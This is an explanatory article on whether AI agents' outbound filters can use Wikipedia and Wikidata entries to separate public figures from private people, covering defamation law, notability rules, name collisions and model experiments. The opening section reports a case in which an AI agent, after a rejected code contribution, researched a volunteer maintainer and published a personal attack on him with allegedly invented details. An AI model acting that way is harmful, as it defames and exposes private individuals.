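# Using Wikipedia and Wikidata to decide who is a public figure: coverage gaps and the errors a filter inherits

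## Public figures, notable people and people with an entry

An AI agent that publishes text will eventually name people. Its operator can add an outbound filter that checks each text before publication and releases, edits or blocks it. One job for such a filter is to let the agent name public figures while withholding the names of private individuals, so it needs a way to tell them apart. An easy way is to look the person up in Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write, or in its sister database Wikidata. This entry test treats anyone with an entry as public and everyone else as private. It fails when a public figure has no entry or a private individual has one, which happens more often than one might expect.

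### The matplotlib case

On 11 February 2026, a text of the kind such a filter should catch appeared on a small website. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun had proposed a minor speed improvement to the code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets AI agents act on a personal computer and across the internet with little supervision. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the affair, notes that the proposal responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which marks tasks that suit newcomers. Matplotlib requires any new code to have a human behind it who understands the change, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

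The agent then went through his record and published a post of about 1,100 words with his full name in the title. In it, the agent claimed that he felt threatened by AI, was insecure and was guarding a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the post also presented invented details as fact and drew on personal information from the wider internet. A second post on the same site, *Two Hours of War* (MJ Rathbun, 2026), lists documenting future incidents as a next step. It also describes how MJ Rathbun searched Shambaugh's contribution history, found seven or more accepted performance improvements, and compared his accepted 25% speedup with its own rejected 36% speedup.

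It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied reviewing the post before it was published, but nobody can verify this. In the fourth post of his series, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Willison found the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent, but pointed out that a person could easily prompt a bot to do it. The answer matters less for a filter, which would check the text regardless of who had the idea.

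The operator also released what he said was the agent's configuration file. Its one rule on private information is not to leak any, and it is followed by the line "Everything else is fair game." Much of the attack drew on material that was already public, such as merged code and comments on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. A rule against leaks doesn't cover such material. Protecting Shambaugh would have taken a rule that barred the agent from publishing claims about a named private individual, even claims based on public material.

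Such a rule has to separate people whose names it blocks from people whose names it allows. A filter that blocked every name would have taken Shambaugh's out of the post, though a link to the closed request would still have led readers to him. It would also stop an agent from reporting what a minister told parliament. If the filter blocked no names, anyone could be treated as Shambaugh was. It is not obvious which group Shambaugh belongs to.

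### What the law means by a public figure

Courts have sorted people this way for decades. The central American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). After a policeman shot a young man, the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz represented the man's family in a civil suit against the policeman. A magazine that published the views of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely portrayed Gertz as the architect of a plot to frame the policeman, called him a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. Under the Court's earlier decisions, public officials and public figures could win a defamation suit only by proving "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Gertz could not prove that, so his case depended on whether he was a public figure.

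The Court recognised two kinds of public figure. All-purpose public figures have such pervasive fame or notoriety that they are public figures in all contexts. More commonly, a person "voluntarily injects himself or is drawn into a particular public controversy" and becomes a limited-purpose public figure, one only for a limited range of issues. The Court found that Gertz was neither. He had published books and served as an officer of civic and professional groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and he had never discussed the litigation with the press. The Court would not "lightly assume" that taking part in community and professional life makes someone a public figure for all purposes. This is a problem for an entry test, because offices held and books published are much of what a biographical entry records.

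The Court drew the distinction for two reasons. Public figures usually have better access to the media and so a more realistic chance of answering a falsehood. More important to the Court, they have generally chosen a prominent role and accepted the scrutiny that comes with it. It thought that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare". Two years later, in *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that heavy press coverage was not enough to make someone a public figure. A magazine had argued that a divorce which had become a "cause celebre" must be a public controversy and the wife a public figure, but the Court refused to equate public controversies with all controversies that interest the public.

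Public-figure status has already mattered in a lawsuit over machine-written text. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT produced a false allegation of embezzlement against him. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). One was that Walters had shown neither negligence nor the actual malice that a public figure must prove. The court classed him as a limited-purpose public figure, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, an analysis by the law firm Haynes Boone. He would have lost on the other grounds anyway, but the case shows that a person whom a court or a filter counts as public has less protection from falsehoods.

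European courts protect privacy as well as reputation, and their rulings also cover true statements and photographs. The European Court of Human Rights' *von Hannover v. Germany II* (2012) sets out a 1998 resolution of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which counts as public figures those who hold public office or use public resources and, more broadly, everyone who plays a role in public life, whether in politics, the economy, the arts or sport. This class is far wider than the American all-purpose one, but belonging to it decides much less of a case. In *Axel Springer v. Germany*, decided on 7 February 2012, whether the report concerned a public figure was one of several factors the Court considered in weighing a newspaper's freedom of expression against a person's private life. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the others as the report's contribution to a debate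 of general interest, its subject, the person's prior conduct, how the paper got the information and whether it was true, the content, form and consequences of the report, and the severity of the sanction.

The Court arrived at this approach after rejecting something rather like an entry test. German courts had classed Princess Caroline of Monaco as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", who had to put up with photographs of her daily life because of who she was. In the first von Hannover judgment, of 2004, the European Court of Human Rights found it hard to agree with that classification. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Balancing Privacy and Public Interest on the Slopes of St. Moritz* recounts that the Court found the photographs added nothing to a debate of general interest, and that the German criteria for separating such figures from "relatively" public ones did not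 protect her private life well enough. The second case concerned holiday photographs. According to a summary by IHREC (2014), Ireland's human rights commission, the German courts by then treated holidays as part of the core of private life even for public figures, but allowed one picture because the article with it discussed the health of her father, the reigning prince. Koltay, a legal scholar, similarly writes that public figures have a narrower sphere of privacy but do not lose it.

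A filter acts before publication, usually on a name and some surrounding text, so its task differs from that of either court. *Gertz* sets out what a plaintiff must prove after a falsehood has been published, and American law does not forbid truthful writing about private people by name. The European balancing test likewise requires a judge who has seen the finished article. A filter's designer can still borrow from both the idea that a person is public in relation to a particular matter. A designer who finds this too fine for everyday use could argue, as the Supreme Court accepted, that weighing every case afresh is unworkable and that broad rules "treat alike various cases involving differences". But the Court's broad rule still took account of the particular controversy, which a bare list of names cannot do.

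By these standards, Shambaugh was clearly not an all-purpose public figure in February 2026. It is less clear whether he was one for the limited matter of AI contributions to matplotlib. He was a gatekeeper for very widely used software and publicly applied a contested policy. But closing one request falls far short of thrusting oneself to the forefront of a controversy, and before the attack he was, like Gertz, known only in some circles.

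The Court's two reasons support different conclusions here. Shambaugh could answer back, and he writes in his third post that he had the time and expertise to spend hours on a rebuttal that same day. But he had removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and was careful about what he posted under his real name, which suggests he wasn't seeking scrutiny. In his second post, he counts himself among the "common people" who now get attacks once largely reserved for public figures, and he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The most defensible answer is probably that his decision on the request was open to criticism by name, while his supposed insecurities and his personal life were not. A filter that can only label the whole person "public" or "private" would be wrong about either the decision or the personal matters.

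### Wikipedia, Wikidata and sitelinks

Wikipedia began in January 2001 and has more than 300 language editions. These are separate encyclopedias that run on the same software. Each has its own editors, articles and rules about which subjects qualify for an article, and creating an article in one edition does not create one in another. The English edition is the largest, with over seven million articles, while some of the smallest have a few thousand or fewer. A statement that someone has a Wikipedia article is therefore incomplete unless it names the language edition.

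Wikidata, which started in 2012, is a database that the language editions of Wikipedia share. Each subject has an item identified by the letter Q and a number; the novelist Douglas Adams is Q42. A person's item contains statements that a program can read directly, which identify the subject as human and give details such as date of birth, occupation and citizenship. It may also contain sitelinks, which connect it to the articles about that person in different language editions. An item can have at most one sitelink per edition, so the number of sitelinks shows roughly how many editions cover the person, and people often use it as a quick measure of fame.

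Many Wikidata items have no sitelinks. Wikidata holds well over 100 million items, far more than any Wikipedia has articles, and its bar for inclusion is lower. Broadly, a subject qualifies if it is clearly identifiable and has serious public references, or if other items need to refer to it. Volunteers have used scripts to create items for large numbers of journal authors, most of whom have no article in any encyclopedia. "Entry" can mean an article or an item, and a filter that accepts any item lets through many more people than one that requires an article.

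### Three groups that overlap

Notability is distinct from both being a public figure and having an entry. It is Wikipedia's test for whether a subject should get its own article, and it depends mainly on coverage in independent, reliable sources. Using entries to identify public figures assumes that public figures are notable and that notable people have entries, and that both hold in reverse, but none of these assumptions is safe. Notability is an editorial judgment about whether there is enough material for an article, and a person can attract plenty of coverage without being a public figure, as in *Firestone*. An article also exists only if a volunteer has written it and no other volunteer has had it deleted.

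The table gives one example of each way a person can belong to some of these groups but not others. Gertz is a real case, and the other examples are general types. A false release means the filter lets a private individual's name through, and a false block means it holds back a public figure's name.

| Public in the matter | Notable | Has an entry | Example | Result of the entry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
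| Yes | Yes | No | A regional minister whom the press covers well but no editor has written about | False block |
| Yes | No | No | A parent who leads a campaign against a school closure, in a text about the closure | False block |
| Yes | No | Yes | A town council candidate who wrote an article about herself that editors have yet to delete | Correct release, by luck |
| No | Yes | Yes | Elmer Gertz, in the matter of the policeman's trial | False release |
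| No | Yes | No | A retired botanist with several long newspaper profiles, in a text about his quarrel with a neighbour | Correct block, by luck |
| No | No | Yes | A junior researcher with a Wikidata item that a script created from a list of authors | False release, if the filter accepts items |

Gertz died in 2000, the year before Wikipedia began, so nobody could have used a Wikipedia entry to decide whether he was a public figure during his lifetime. He now has an article in the English edition, which covers his legal career and the libel suit for which lawyers mainly remember him. He therefore has an entry partly because a court ruled that he was not a public figure.

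Unlike the other two columns, the first depends on what the agent is writing. A language edition either has an article about someone or does not, but the same person can be public in one text and private in the next. The school campaigner becomes a private individual again when the subject is her health. Even an encyclopedia with no gaps could show only who is prominent, not whether a given text keeps to the matter that made them prominent.

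The columns can also affect one another over time. After the attack Shambaugh talked to several reporters, and by 19 February the security writer Bruce Schneier was linking to a Wall Street Journal article on the case (Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*). Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* later said matplotlib had become "a global phenomenon". Shambaugh is now plausibly a limited-purpose public figure on the subject of agents that attack people, because he has argued about it in public. However, the test in *Gertz* depends on a person's part in the controversy that gave rise to the defamation, and here most of the publicity came afterwards. Notability is also based on news coverage. If Wikipedia's rules on people known for a single event allowed it, an editor could write an article about him from reports that exist only because an agent attacked him.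 A filter that checks for an entry would then release the next agent's post about him, on any subject.

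## How a filter uses an entry to decide who is public

An entry test has five steps. The filter detects a name in the agent's text, finds entries that might match it, uses the context to choose one, applies a threshold to that entry, and releases or blocks the name. The last two steps use only the chosen entry, so they can't correct a wrong match.

### One sentence through the filter

Suppose an agent writing a neighbourhood newsletter drafts the sentence "Mike Smith, who keeps the allotment society's accounts, owes it £400 after a day at the races." The society and its treasurer are invented. This Mike Smith is a retired electrician with no entry in Wikipedia or Wikidata.

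The filter must first detect that the sentence names someone. It uses named entity recognition, software that marks which words refer to people, places or organisations. A name like "Mike Smith" is easy to detect, but detectors make many mistakes. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) ran a Microsoft detector over 12.8 million images and captions from the web. It flagged names in about 1.3 million captions, but when the team inspected its output, they found that many of the detections of names and other personal details were false.

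A detector can also miss a person whom the text describes without naming. If the agent had written "the allotment society's treasurer", the filter would have had no name to look up, though every member would know who was meant. To catch such descriptions, *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) uses lists of person-related terms from Wikidata, such as positions held and manners of death, to train a detector that marks phrases as well as names. It uses Wikidata only to find what might need hiding. One of its test sets is 553 Wikipedia biographies in which annotators marked the identifying details to mask, even though every subject has an article.

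Next, the filter searches article titles, or the labels and aliases in Wikidata, for "Mike Smith". It finds dozens of people, including an American jockey, a Canadian ice hockey goaltender and a late BBC broadcaster. The electrician isn't among them, and nothing in the results indicates that anyone is missing.

Choosing between the candidates is called entity linking. A typical linker scores each candidate by how often the name refers to that person, which it can estimate from links within Wikipedia, and by how well the surrounding words match the person's entry. The allotment society doesn't match any of the entries, but "the races" matches the jockey's. A linker designed to allow for missing entries could reject all the candidates. A simpler one always returns the best match, even if it is poor, so it would choose the jockey.

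In the fourth step, the filter checks whether the jockey is prominent enough. The loosest threshold accepts any entry. A stricter filter might require a minimum number of sitelinks or page views, or an occupation from an approved list. The jockey won the American Triple Crown in 2018 and would meet most of these requirements. The filter therefore releases the sentence, and the electrician's neighbours read about his debt because he shares the jockey's name. If nobody with an entry had shared his name, the search would have returned nothing and the filter would have blocked the sentence.

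### The argument behind the test

The entry test rests on six premises:

1. **Matching:** the name in the text refers to the person in the entry.
2. **Admission:** the entry exists because independent sources covered that person.
3. **Status:** a person whom independent sources have covered in this way is a public figure.
4. **Currency:** this is still true when the agent publishes.
5. **Permission:** because the person is public, the agent may publish this statement about them.
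6. **Completeness:** public figures have entries.

Releasing a name is justified only if the first five conditions all hold. Blocking a name depends on the sixth, that public figures have entries, because only then does a missing entry show that someone is not a public figure. Either justification can fail without the other. For example, an encyclopedia could have strict standards for entries and still leave out most of the world's mayors. The filter's releases would then be sound, but it would also block many names it should release.

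The treasurer's case fails at matching, so the other premises are irrelevant. A sentence about the jockey's medical history would satisfy the first four premises but fail at permission, since even public figures keep some privacy. An article about Scott Shambaugh based on news reports of the attack would satisfy admission but leave status in doubt.

Raising the threshold makes the premises about admission and status more likely to hold, because people with articles in twenty languages, for example, are more likely to have had real independent coverage and to be public figures. It makes the completeness premise less likely to hold, because fewer public figures have that many articles. It doesn't help with permission, because even a very famous person's medical records are private.

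### Two systems that look names up

The clearest published example of an entry test comes from a research project on fake news in Poland, described in *POLygraph* (Dzienisiewicz, Graliński and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected news articles and tweets, and wanted to keep the names of public figures while removing those of private citizens. In their tool, a language model for Polish finds names, and pattern-matching rules find other details such as phone numbers, tax numbers and home addresses. A "privacy checker" then treats all of these as private except names that appear in an index of public figures. The index covers people with Polish or English entries in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

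This is an entry test with the lowest possible threshold. As the paper describes it, the checker looks up names but has no step for working out which person a name refers to. Piotr Nowak, for example, is a former footballer and coach with a Wikipedia article, but Piotr is a common first name in Poland and Nowak is the country's most common surname. The checker would presumably leave the name in the text whichever Piotr Nowak it referred to. Polish grammar could cause the opposite error. Names change their endings, so the politician Donald Tusk's name becomes "Donalda Tuska" in some sentences, and a plain lookup would miss it unless the tool first restored the basic form.

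Dzienisiewicz and colleagues do not evaluate the checker, so their paper shows that such a filter exists but not how often it makes either error. The omission is understandable because the paper is about a dataset and the privacy tool is a side matter. Treating names as private by default is also the safer choice when exposing someone would do more damage than hiding a minister.

Hong and colleagues used a similar-looking method for a different purpose, to audit what personal information was in CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image links and captions used to train AI models. They searched a subset of it for names from Pantheon, a list of people with Wikipedia biographies in many languages. The version they used had about 48,000 people who were alive when it was compiled and had biographies in at least 15 languages. The search found 45,829 of these names across roughly 113,000 samples. Most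 of the samples named people from the United States and Britain, and Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else.

The team excluded names that also belong to designer brands, and expressions such as "50 Cent" that can mean something other than a person. These exclusions wouldn't remove an ordinary person who shares a celebrity's name. Missing these namesakes is tolerable in an audit, since a few of them hardly change the picture of who dominates the dataset. But a filter decides about each person separately, so the same mistake can lead it to treat a private person as public.

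### What a threshold measures

Pantheon has used different cut-offs. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (Yu, Ronen and colleagues, 2015) included the 11,341 people with biographies in more than 25 language editions. It also gave each person a popularity score based on the number of languages, page views and the time since the person's birth. Such a score makes sense for comparing people from different eras, but it would be odd for a filter to treat someone as more public because they were born earlier. The later version of Pantheon has the lower cut-off that the CommonPool auditors relied on. *How the medium shapes the message* (2015) gives this cut-off as more than 15 editions in one place and more than 14 in another. A filter would have to choose between them, though the choice affects only people with exactly 15.

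*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), an experiment on how language models treat famous names, uses a third threshold. It needed control names that weren't famous, so it excluded any name shared by a person with ten or more sitelinks. Ten, 15 and 25 each suited the project that chose them, but none of these projects was trying to separate public figures from private people. All three thresholds depend on how many languages cover a person, so a member of a small country's parliament can be known to every voter there and still fall short with articles in only two languages. People can also inflate their own count by having short articles about themselves created in many editions.

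Page views heavily favour entertainers, although they seem a more direct measure of public interest. For the same experiment, Wang and Song took the 1,000 articles about people with the most views on the English Wikipedia between October 2025 and October 2026, and removed five that were not about individuals. Of the remaining 995 people, 382 were in film and television, 229 in sport and 147 in music, together making up 76% of the list. Another 123 (12%) were in politics, and the other 114 were spread across all other fields, including science, business, religion and law.

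An agent that could name only these people could discuss almost any leading actor but hardly any judges. Yet the argument for naming people without their consent is strongest when they hold power over others. The cut-off would have to be much lower to include more officials, because readers look up actors after watching a film but rarely look up many of the officials whose decisions affect thousands of people.

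Page views also rise when something happens to a person. Wang and Song sorted their 995 people by whether attention to them was sustained, intermittent or concentrated in a single month, so some of the most-viewed people ranked that high because of one burst of interest. A page-view threshold would treat publicity as proof of public status, an inference the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Firestone*. It would also remove a person's protection in the month the attention arrived, when they were likely to need it most.

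Occupation or office is probably the most defensible of the usual thresholds. A filter could read from Wikidata that someone is a member of parliament, which bears directly on whether their votes are open to discussion. Broad occupations such as "writer" are less useful, because that label covers both a columnist who seeks arguments every week and a poet who has never given an interview. Gertz's published books did not make him a public figure.

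### The million celebrities of MS-Celeb-1M

In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) proposed a test of whether software could recognise a million celebrities from their photographs. They took the names from Freebase, a public database of people, places and other subjects that has since closed. They selected its entries for real people, ranked them by how often each person appeared on the web, and kept the top million. They state that everyone on the list had to have received public attention at some time.

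By the paper's count, the most famous people on the list each appeared in more than a million web documents, but over 90% of the list appeared in fewer than 30. Microsoft also released about 10 million photographs of the 100,000 people at the top of the ranking. It follows from these counts that the lowest-ranked of those 100,000 also appeared in fewer than 30 documents.

The researchers wanted obscure people in the test because a system that recognised only film stars would have been less of an achievement. They adjusted their sampling until about a quarter of the 1,500 people in the test came from the bottom 90% of the list. They called these people "tail celebrities", though someone in this group might have only one to ten mentions on the entire web and would not be a celebrity in the usual sense. The list ended at the millionth name because the researchers wanted a very large recognition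 problem.

Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, searched the Wikipedia descriptions of the people with photographs in the dataset and found 798 journalists, with 69,219 images between them. The dataset or its longer list of names also included academics, artists and activists, several of them critics of face recognition or surveillance, such as the digital rights activist Jillian York and the artist Trevor Paglen. Harvey objected that many of these people had an online presence only because their work required one.

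*Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a 2019 Financial Times report in the Irish Times, describes several people in the MS-Celeb-1M dataset as arguably private individuals. One of them, Julie Brill, had been a commissioner of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, and it is hard to see how she is private with respect to her decisions in office. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer also in the dataset, told the paper, "I am in no sense a public person." This too seems overstated with respect to his published work, but his writing gave nobody a reason to train recognition software on his face. Much of the complaint against MS-Celeb-1M is therefore about permission. Even when someone on the list did have a public role, that role didn't justify what Microsoft did with the entry.

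Sources disagree about when and why Microsoft withdrew the dataset. The Financial Times reported on companies' use of it in April 2019, and Microsoft later took the website down. Harvey dates the removal to April in one place and May in another, while *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) dates it to June. Microsoft told the Financial Times that the research challenge was over and that the employee who ran the site had left. A survey of datasets, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), instead attributes the withdrawal to the discovery that the set included people who simply had to maintain an online presence. Harvey had made this criticism, and it may well have influenced the decision. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suggested to the Financial Times that company lawyers were worried about European rules on biometric data. Microsoft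 said it knew of no such problem.

By then other researchers had copies of both the photographs and the names. Harvey reports that a laboratory run jointly by the Chinese company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched for the names and collected about 7 million images of a further 285,000 people. *WebFace260M* (2022) then reused the million Freebase names and added 3 million from the film database IMDb. IMDb had nearly 4 million names, and the researchers left out some because search engines had no public image of them, so a film credit and a photograph online were nearly enough for someone to count as a celebrity in the new dataset.

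A filter's designer could make the same mistake with a ready-made list of "notable people" or "celebrities". The label is only the list makers' description of these people. To learn whether they are public figures, the designer would have to find out how the makers chose them and for what purpose.

### Name collisions

A name collision occurs when a private individual shares a name with someone who has an entry. Every collision leads to a false release if the filter only looks up the name, as the POLygraph checker appears to do. A filter that uses entity linking may avoid this error, because the context may show that the text is about somebody else.

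Builders of face datasets also had to deal with shared names, because a search for photographs of one Mike Smith returns pictures of others. Guo and colleagues note that earlier projects usually dropped such names. Guo's team instead linked each photograph to a particular Freebase entry, to keep the actress Anne Hathaway separate from Shakespeare's wife. For the test set, they searched for each person's name together with their profession, and at least two people checked every image, opening the original web page where necessary. Labelling about 30,000 images this way took hundreds of hours. An outbound filter has to decide automatically which person a name refers to, often from a single sentence.

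A designer might give the job to a language model, which can read the sentence and compare it with the entry. An experiment by Wang and Song offers some indirect evidence on how well this would work, although they did not test entity linkers. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of the 995 most-viewed figures, and asked three commercial models to record each person's occupation, age bracket and country from the text alone. They also tested the same texts with invented names and with names that differed from the famous one by a single character.

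When a text contradicted the famous person's biography, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model answered with a remembered fact about the celebrity. This is encouraging for entity linking because it suggests that current models will use clear evidence that a text is about a namesake. Errors occurred when the text gave no such evidence. One text said only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave her occupation as entertainment. It supplied the celebrity's occupation for 17% of such texts, but never did so when the name was invented. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that the text did not allow a conclusion.

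A filter would process many such texts, because a short post about a neighbour seldom mentions his age and profession. The errors would also be easy to miss in testing. Of the 359 unsupported answers that GPT-5.6 Luna gave for famous names, 354 were true of the celebrity. Anyone who checked them against Wikidata would have judged almost all of them correct, even though nothing in the texts showed that the person described was the celebrity.

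Wang and Song found two ways to stop this, but neither is much use to a filter. One was to replace the name with a placeholder, which would leave the filter with nothing to look up. The other was to add a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure. This was always true in the experiment, but a filter also has to recognise the real Sheryl Crow when an agent writes about her concert. If it treated every famous name as a namesake's, it would block the text about her.

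Errors were also more common for the names of people with sustained public attention. For those names, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation about 31 percentage points more often than for invented names, compared with about 7 points for people whose attention came in a single month. The number of page views made no clear difference, perhaps because everyone in the sample was very widely viewed. Conventional linkers may have the same bias, because they use past references to a name as evidence, and most of those are to its best-known bearer. The private people most exposed would then be those who share a name with someone long famous. A high threshold gives them little protection, because the famous namesake passes it.

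Small differences in spelling also cause collisions. A filter has to allow for misspellings and variant forms, or it will block public figures whenever an agent mistypes their names. But a tolerant search also returns people whose names are merely similar. When Wang and Song changed one character in a celebrity's name, the models connected the result with that celebrity in 66% to 95% of cases. Wang and Song had invited the models to point out such resemblances, so these answers were not mistakes, but they show how readily a model will propose a famous candidate for a name that belongs to someone else. The models also treated 5% to 20% of the invented names as the names of specific known people, which is a good reason to require the filter to find an actual entry before it releases anything.

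The experiment matched its invented names to each celebrity's region but does not break these errors down by region, so it is harder to establish how much they vary between naming traditions. There are still good reasons to expect a difference. About one in five South Koreans has the surname Kim, and around a third of Vietnamese people are called Nguyễn, so people there are more likely to share a full name with someone who has an entry. Chinese names become harder to tell apart when written in the Latin alphabet. Several names that differ in Chinese characters all become "Zhang Wei", and the English Wikipedia has articles on many people of that name.

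Rules about what a name looks like can cause the opposite error. In one part of their audit, Hong and colleagues discarded detected names that did not consist of two words, which was a reasonable way to have less to examine by hand. In a filter, the same rule would miss many Indonesians, who often have a single name, and many people from Spain and Latin America who use two surnames. If the filter by default releases whatever it hasn't recognised as a name, it will release their names unchecked.

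A designer could also follow the older face datasets and refuse to decide about ambiguous names. The filter would release such a name only if the text independently identified the person in the entry, for example by mentioning their office or a work they are known for. This would have protected the allotment society's treasurer, unless the filter counted "the races" as sufficient identification. Under this rule, an agent could mention a public figure with a common name only by also saying who they were. That is easy to do in a text about a government minister, and the filter could return the text for the agent to add the missing detail and resubmit.

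## Notability rules and deletion disputes

Even a filter that always matched names to the right people would depend on volunteers' decisions about who gets an entry. When it releases a name, it relies on two assumptions: that the entry exists because independent sources covered the person, and that such coverage makes someone a public figure. English Wikipedia's rules only partly support the first assumption, and its rules on living people are hard to reconcile with the second.

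### Who qualifies for an article

The basic test in Wikipedia's notability guideline for people is coverage in published secondary sources that are independent of each other and of the person. Several moderately detailed sources can be enough together, but passing mentions usually aren't. Primary sources, such as a birth certificate or a court file, may support a fact in an article but don't count towards notability.

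People in some fields can qualify in another way. Editors presume that politicians and judges are notable if they have held national office or, in federal countries, state or provincial office. Holding local office isn't enough, so local politicians need press coverage. Athletes could once qualify by playing one match in a listed professional league, but editors abolished most such rules in 2022. An athlete's article must now cite at least one source that covers the person in some depth, and a statistics database doesn't count.

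Wikipedia's notability rules for academics are the most distinctive. XOR'easter and Bayer (2023), in *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*, explain that an academic needs to meet only one of eight criteria. Heavily cited research can be enough, as can a named professorship or a fellowship of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. A chemist may therefore have an article because other chemists cite her papers, even if no newspaper has mentioned her. The citations are good independent evidence about her work, but they don't show that she has a public role outside chemistry.

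Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a subject that passes one of these tests is presumed to merit an article, but editors may still delete the article or merge it into another, especially if they can't find adequate sources.

News coverage can also fall short. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, in its wording of May 2024, tells editors generally to avoid an article about someone when three conditions all hold:

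- Reliable sources cover the person only in the context of a single event.
- The person is otherwise low-profile and likely to remain so.
- The event was not significant, or the person's role in it was not substantial or not well documented.

John Hinckley Jr. has an article because his attempt to assassinate President Reagan was a significant event and his role was substantial and well documented. For people who do meet all three conditions of the one-event rule, it is usually better to cover them in an article about the event and redirect their name there. The rule resembles *Firestone*, where heavy press coverage did not make someone a public figure, but it is weaker because a private person with a large and well-documented part in a major event can still get an article.

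The same policy has separate rules for public figures and relatively unknown people. Editors may include a well-documented allegation against a public figure even if the subject dislikes all mention of it. For someone less known, they should keep to material relevant to the person's notability and take special care with anything that might harm that person's reputation. They must also seriously consider leaving out a criminal accusation against someone who is not a public figure unless a court has convicted that person. These protections apply whether or not the person is notable enough for an article, so Wikipedia's editors do not treat having an article as proof of being a public figure.

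A filter that checks only whether someone has an entry ignores that distinction. Suppose a little-known mathematician has a Wikipedia article about her theorems, and editors following the policy have left out her bitter divorce. The filter finds the article, classes her as public and releases an agent's paragraph about the divorce, so the editors' omission doesn't protect her.

### Wikidata's lower bar

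The marketing agency V9 Digital says in *How to Create a Wikidata Item That Holds Up* that either a Wikipedia article or serious public references to a clearly identifiable person are enough to justify a Wikidata item. Those references don't have to discuss the person at length. A university staff page and a library catalogue might be enough.

A person can also have an item just because another item refers to them. For example, a state governor's husband can have an item so that hers can link to it, and a journal paper's authors can have items so that the paper's item can link to them. Neither the husband nor the authors need independent coverage, so the admission premise fails for them by design.

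These items are also hard to match to the right person. XOR'easter and Bayer's research roundup includes a study of Wikidata items that have no Wikipedia article. The study calls these items orphans and describes them as often incomplete and poorly maintained. When an item records only a name and an occupation, entity linking has little information to distinguish its subject from other people with the same name. A filter that required at least one sitelink would exclude most relatives and single-paper authors.

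### Five hard cases

The table applies the rules to five people whose status is debatable. The answers are the likely outcomes in a typical case, because Wikipedia and Wikidata decide case by case and the law varies between countries.

| Person | Article in English Wikipedia? | Wikidata item? | Public figure in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of a widely reported crime | Usually not, though the name may redirect to an article about the crime | Possible, if the item for the crime needs to refer to the victim | Usually not |
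| Author of one scientific paper | No | Likely, often made by a script | No, though anyone may criticise the paper |
| Governor's husband with no public role | No, though her article may name him | Likely, as her spouse | Usually not |
| Mayor of a town of 3,000 people | Only with substantial press coverage | Likely, if public sources list the mayors | Yes, in matters of office |
| Volunteer maintainer of widely used software | Rarely | Possible, as one of its developers | Perhaps, on decisions about the software |

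All five people would probably fail Wikipedia's notability rules, but all five could qualify for Wikidata items. The law treats the mayor and the victim differently, but neither site's rules do. A designer who accepts Wikidata items so that the filter doesn't block the mayor's name would also release the victim's name. Requiring a Wikipedia article would protect the victim but also block the mayor's name.

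The law can do much more to protect a victim than withhold public-figure status. In England and Wales, it is a crime to publish the identity of someone who reports a rape during that person's lifetime, unless they consent. Wikipedia's living-persons policy similarly forbids editors to take part in or prolong a person's victimisation. But it allows an article about a victim in some cases, and a filter that relies on Wikipedia would then allow the name in any context.

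Publishing one paper is unlikely to make someone a public figure. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued a senator who had mocked his research on aggression in monkeys as a waste of public money. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the scientist was not a public figure, even though he had published in professional journals and received public grants.

Under defamation law, the mayor's status depends on the office, so even a mayor unknown outside the town must accept criticism of official decisions. Wikipedia's editors instead look for enough published material to write an article, and a small town may have no newspaper to produce it. The entry test would then stop an agent from reporting how the mayor spent public money, in a place where few other people are reporting it.

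Scott Shambaugh is a real example of the volunteer maintainer. Before February 2026, most of the record of his work on matplotlib was on GitHub, a primary source that wouldn't have helped him qualify. Reporting since then has mainly covered one event, the agent's attack, so the first condition of the one-event rule may well hold. The second is debatable, because he has spoken to reporters and written a series of posts about the case. Editors might also find that the event was significant and his role well documented, in which case the third condition fails and the rule doesn't prevent an article. They could still reasonably prefer an article about the incident, with his name redirecting to it.

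In *Hutchinson*, the Court added that people accused of defamation cannot create their own defence by making their target a public figure. A test that treats anyone with an entry as a public figure lacks this safeguard, so it would include a person whose article exists only because of an attack on them.

### How editors remove an article

Anyone whose account is a few days old and has made ten edits can publish an article on English Wikipedia without approval. Other editors apply the notability rules afterwards, and *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) distinguishes several routes for doing so.

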